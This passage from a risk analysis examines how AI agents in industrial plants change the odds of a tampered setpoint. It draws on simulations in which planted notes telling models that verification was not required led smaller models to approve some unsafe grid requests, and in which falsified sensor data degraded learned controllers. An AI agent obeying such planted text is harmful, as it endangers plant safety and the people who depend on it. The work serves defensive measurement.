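The formula treats the routes as independent, but one stolen password can open several. Infosecurity Magazine reports that compromise of logins shared between IT and OT was one of the two most common types of incident in the main SANS survey, named by 31 percent. In the historical incidents that Palo Alto Networks and its partners studied, the early phase of an attack lasted 185 days on average, long enough for an intruder in the office network to find the password for the agent's cloud account.

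This kind of overlap makes the table's totals too high. If intruders in the weak plant get the agent's cloud account only in years when they also succeed through the business network, the account adds nothing to the total, which is 7.3 percent instead of 8.2 percent.

The agent can also raise the chance on a route that existed without it, in which case the totals are too low. In the earlier example, an agent on an isolated network needed 28 deliveries a year on top of the existing 40. If the weak plant's chance on the removable-media route rises in proportion, from 2 to 3.4 percent, its total becomes 9.5 percent. The well-defended plant's total rises from 3.9 to 4.3 percent.

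Defences can also fail together. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local electricity grid with 26 solar installations. An automatic gate approves a request to let some of them export more power if its model of the grid predicts a safe voltage. When an attacker falsified the readings from the installations, the gate approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests, even though it included a standard test for bad data. Asking the same installations for new readings hardly helped. Checking requests against four electricity meters that the attacker could not reach cut unsafe approvals to about 3 percent, but the gate also rejected 22 percent of the safe requests, in a test where every request was close to the limit. Attacks designed for the improved gate got 20 percent of the unsafe requests through.

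A PLC rule for the tank therefore does not count as a second defence if it uses the same networked thermometer as the agent.

### What a captured agent gives an intruder

An intruder who takes over a working agent may also do better than one who gains access elsewhere in the plant. Many of the attacking runs in PLCBench stalled because they could not get the controller to respond. Zhou and colleagues also ran 60 attacks on a software controller that needed only one common protocol. All 60 changed a value that affects the process, and half caused a lasting physical effect. On commercial controllers, 57 percent of runs changed such a value and 31 percent caused a lasting physical effect.

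The tank's agent already has a working connection to the PLC, permission to write to it and a record of how the tank responds, so an intruder who controls the agent starts with what many of the attacking runs lacked. This is an inference, since nobody in PLCBench attacked a plant through its agent. Attackers do seem to want to know how a plant responds. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes Dragos' finding that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops. They collected configuration and alarm files so they would not have to guess how a process behaves.

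This would raise the tampered component's chance in the table relative to the others, because a break-in there is more likely to end in a changed setpoint. The effect is smaller if the agent's account can write only one value and the PLC limits that value's range.

### How bad the result is

The formula treats a setpoint of 73 °C the same as one of 60 °C. Suppose a spoiled batch costs €50,000, and the PLC accepts only 72 to 80 °C from the agent. Someone who steals the agent's account or plants a note can then do little more than wear out the heater, which would cost perhaps €1,000. Assume that the old routes and the tampered component can still lead to a spoiled batch, because an intruder who uses them may get around the PLC's limits.

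The well-defended plant's expected loss without an agent is 1.5 percent of €50,000, or about €750 a year. With the agent, it is about €1,000. The agent multiplies the chance of a changed setpoint by 2.6 but raises the expected loss by only about a third. Without the limits in the PLC, the expected loss with the agent would be nearly €2,000.

Survey data also suggest that the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. In its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. Regulated sites may differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

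A shared supplier can make many plants fail at once, even though each plant's chance of failure stays the same. If fifty factories each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of getting a bad setpoint through the agent's supplier account, this will happen to one of them every two years on average. If a single break-in at the supplier affects all fifty, the average number of failures is the same, but all fifty happen together about once a century. The difference hardly matters for tanks of liquid, but it does for district heating, because nobody would have spare heat to lend if fifty plants failed in the same cold week.

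### Agents that close a route

An agent can also make a plant safer by replacing a riskier practice. Suppose operators adjust the tank's setpoint from home at night through a remote access page that is open to the internet, and staff approve the logins by phone if they recognise the caller's voice. If the agent makes this remote work unnecessary, the factory can close the page and stop approving logins this way.

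The agent's three routes multiply the chance of a year without a changed setpoint by 0.975. To offset this, the agent has to remove an existing route with about a 2.5 percent yearly chance of causing a changed setpoint. In the weak plant, that would be most of the 3 percent business-network route. If the remote page accounts for 2 of those 3 points, closing it brings the total with the agent to 6.3 percent, slightly worse than the 5.9 percent without the agent. In the well-defended plant, no existing route is large enough to offset the risk the agent adds.

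This credit is also easy to overstate, because the factory could have closed the page without an agent, for example by putting the night-time setpoint on a timer. The staff may well keep the page for emergencies, in which case adding the agent has not closed it.

### Published comparisons

The best replacement for the made-up numbers would be paired security tests, in which testers attack the same plant with and without its agent. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a working plant, but two simulations come close.

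Xia's study also compared two kinds of decision-maker for the simulated grid: a simple script that trusted the readings, and three Claude language models that could consult the independent meters. With falsified solar readings, the script carried out all 29 unsafe requests against each of two attackers. The models caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, so their true violation rate is probably below about 2 percent. When Xia added a planted note saying that verification was not required, the smallest model caused violations in 2 of 29 unsafe requests, the middle one in 1 and the largest in none.

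The independent meters, rather than the AI, seem to have closed the large route, and a plant could use them without a language model. A second script, which followed fixed rules and read the same meters, also let no unsafe request through, with or without the note. It allowed 87 percent of the safe extra power, while the models allowed 68 to 76 percent. The models may have done better when the grid's wiring records were wrong. They had violations in 4, 1 and 0 of 23 unsafe requests, compared with 6 for the script, though these numbers are small.

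Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. A learned controller can turn the front turbine slightly so that its wake misses the one behind. They compared this with a plant that has no such controller, where both turbines face the wind. When a second AI falsified the sensor readings, a controller trained only on ordinary sensor noise produced up to 39 percent less power than the plant without a controller. A controller trained against such attackers still produced 7.9 percent more than that plant in its worst case.

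The researchers also tried a controller that calculates the turbines' angles from a model of the wake and applies them relative to the true wind direction. At worst, false data could return the turbines to facing the wind, cancelling the controller's benefit. A designer who can build the same constraint into an agent limits the severity of an attack without having to estimate its likelihood.

The 39 percent probably overstates what an attacker could add through the agent, because the comparison plant had the true wind direction and nobody attacked its sensors. Quick and colleagues also warn that results varied widely between training runs. The test used only two turbines in smooth air, a much simpler setting than a wind farm.

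Both studies start with an attacker who can already falsify data. Each yearly chance in the table is the chance that somebody reaches a route multiplied by the chance that the attack then works, and the studies help estimate only the second factor. Nobody has published figures for the first. For steering through data, the second factor ranges from none of 60 runs in *SiLR* to about 12 percent of sessions for the most vulnerable model that Lee and colleagues tested. If an outsider managed to plant text in one year out of ten and one attempt in ten worked, the result would be the 1 percent in the table.

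Two US projects could produce better tests. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, which lets users change one part of an AI system, such as its tools or its environment, and measure the effect. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes STAISYS, a project to build AI into emulated energy systems and measure the impact of different attack routes, along with the uncertainty. Neither announcement gives results or mentions a version of the same system without the AI, which a paired test needs.

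### What to measure

A useful paired test would give similar attackers the same time and starting point against both versions of a plant, and record each setpoint they changed and how they changed it. Different teams should attack the two versions, since a team that had broken into one would already be familiar with the other. Researchers would need about 160 attempts on each version to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 45 percent one with reasonable confidence. No operator would allow that many attacks on a working plant, but researchers could run them on a test bench. PLCBench's 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, so 320 similar runs would take about 157 hours.

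Such tests don't measure how often attackers try, so estimating the yearly chances also requires incident reports. Investigators would have to record whether the plant had an AI agent, whether the agent could write to the controls, and whether the intruder used the agent's account, data or computer. They should also be able to answer "unknown". No published collection of incidents appears to record this. Help Net Security's list of entry routes from the SANS survey on AI threats includes no AI component, and respondents whose attackers got in through the agent's supplier would probably have chosen "supply chain".

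Even good records would accumulate slowly. If one in ten of the 57 attacks in 2025 had hit a plant with a write-capable agent, that would be about six cases. In the table, routes through the agent make up 28 percent of the weak plant's risk and 62 percent of the well-defended plant's. About two of the six attacks would then have come through the agent if the plants were weak, and about four if they were well defended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five years at that rate, the figures would be about 8 and 18 out of 28, which is a clear difference.

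Many plants also don't keep the evidence that investigators need. After a break-in at a US utility in May 2025, investigators could not confirm whether the attackers had moved towards the control systems, because the neighbouring networks had too little monitoring. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by Nozomi and another security vendor, in which only 11.9 percent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. A plant without such a map would have trouble telling an investigator whether an attack could have gone through its agent.
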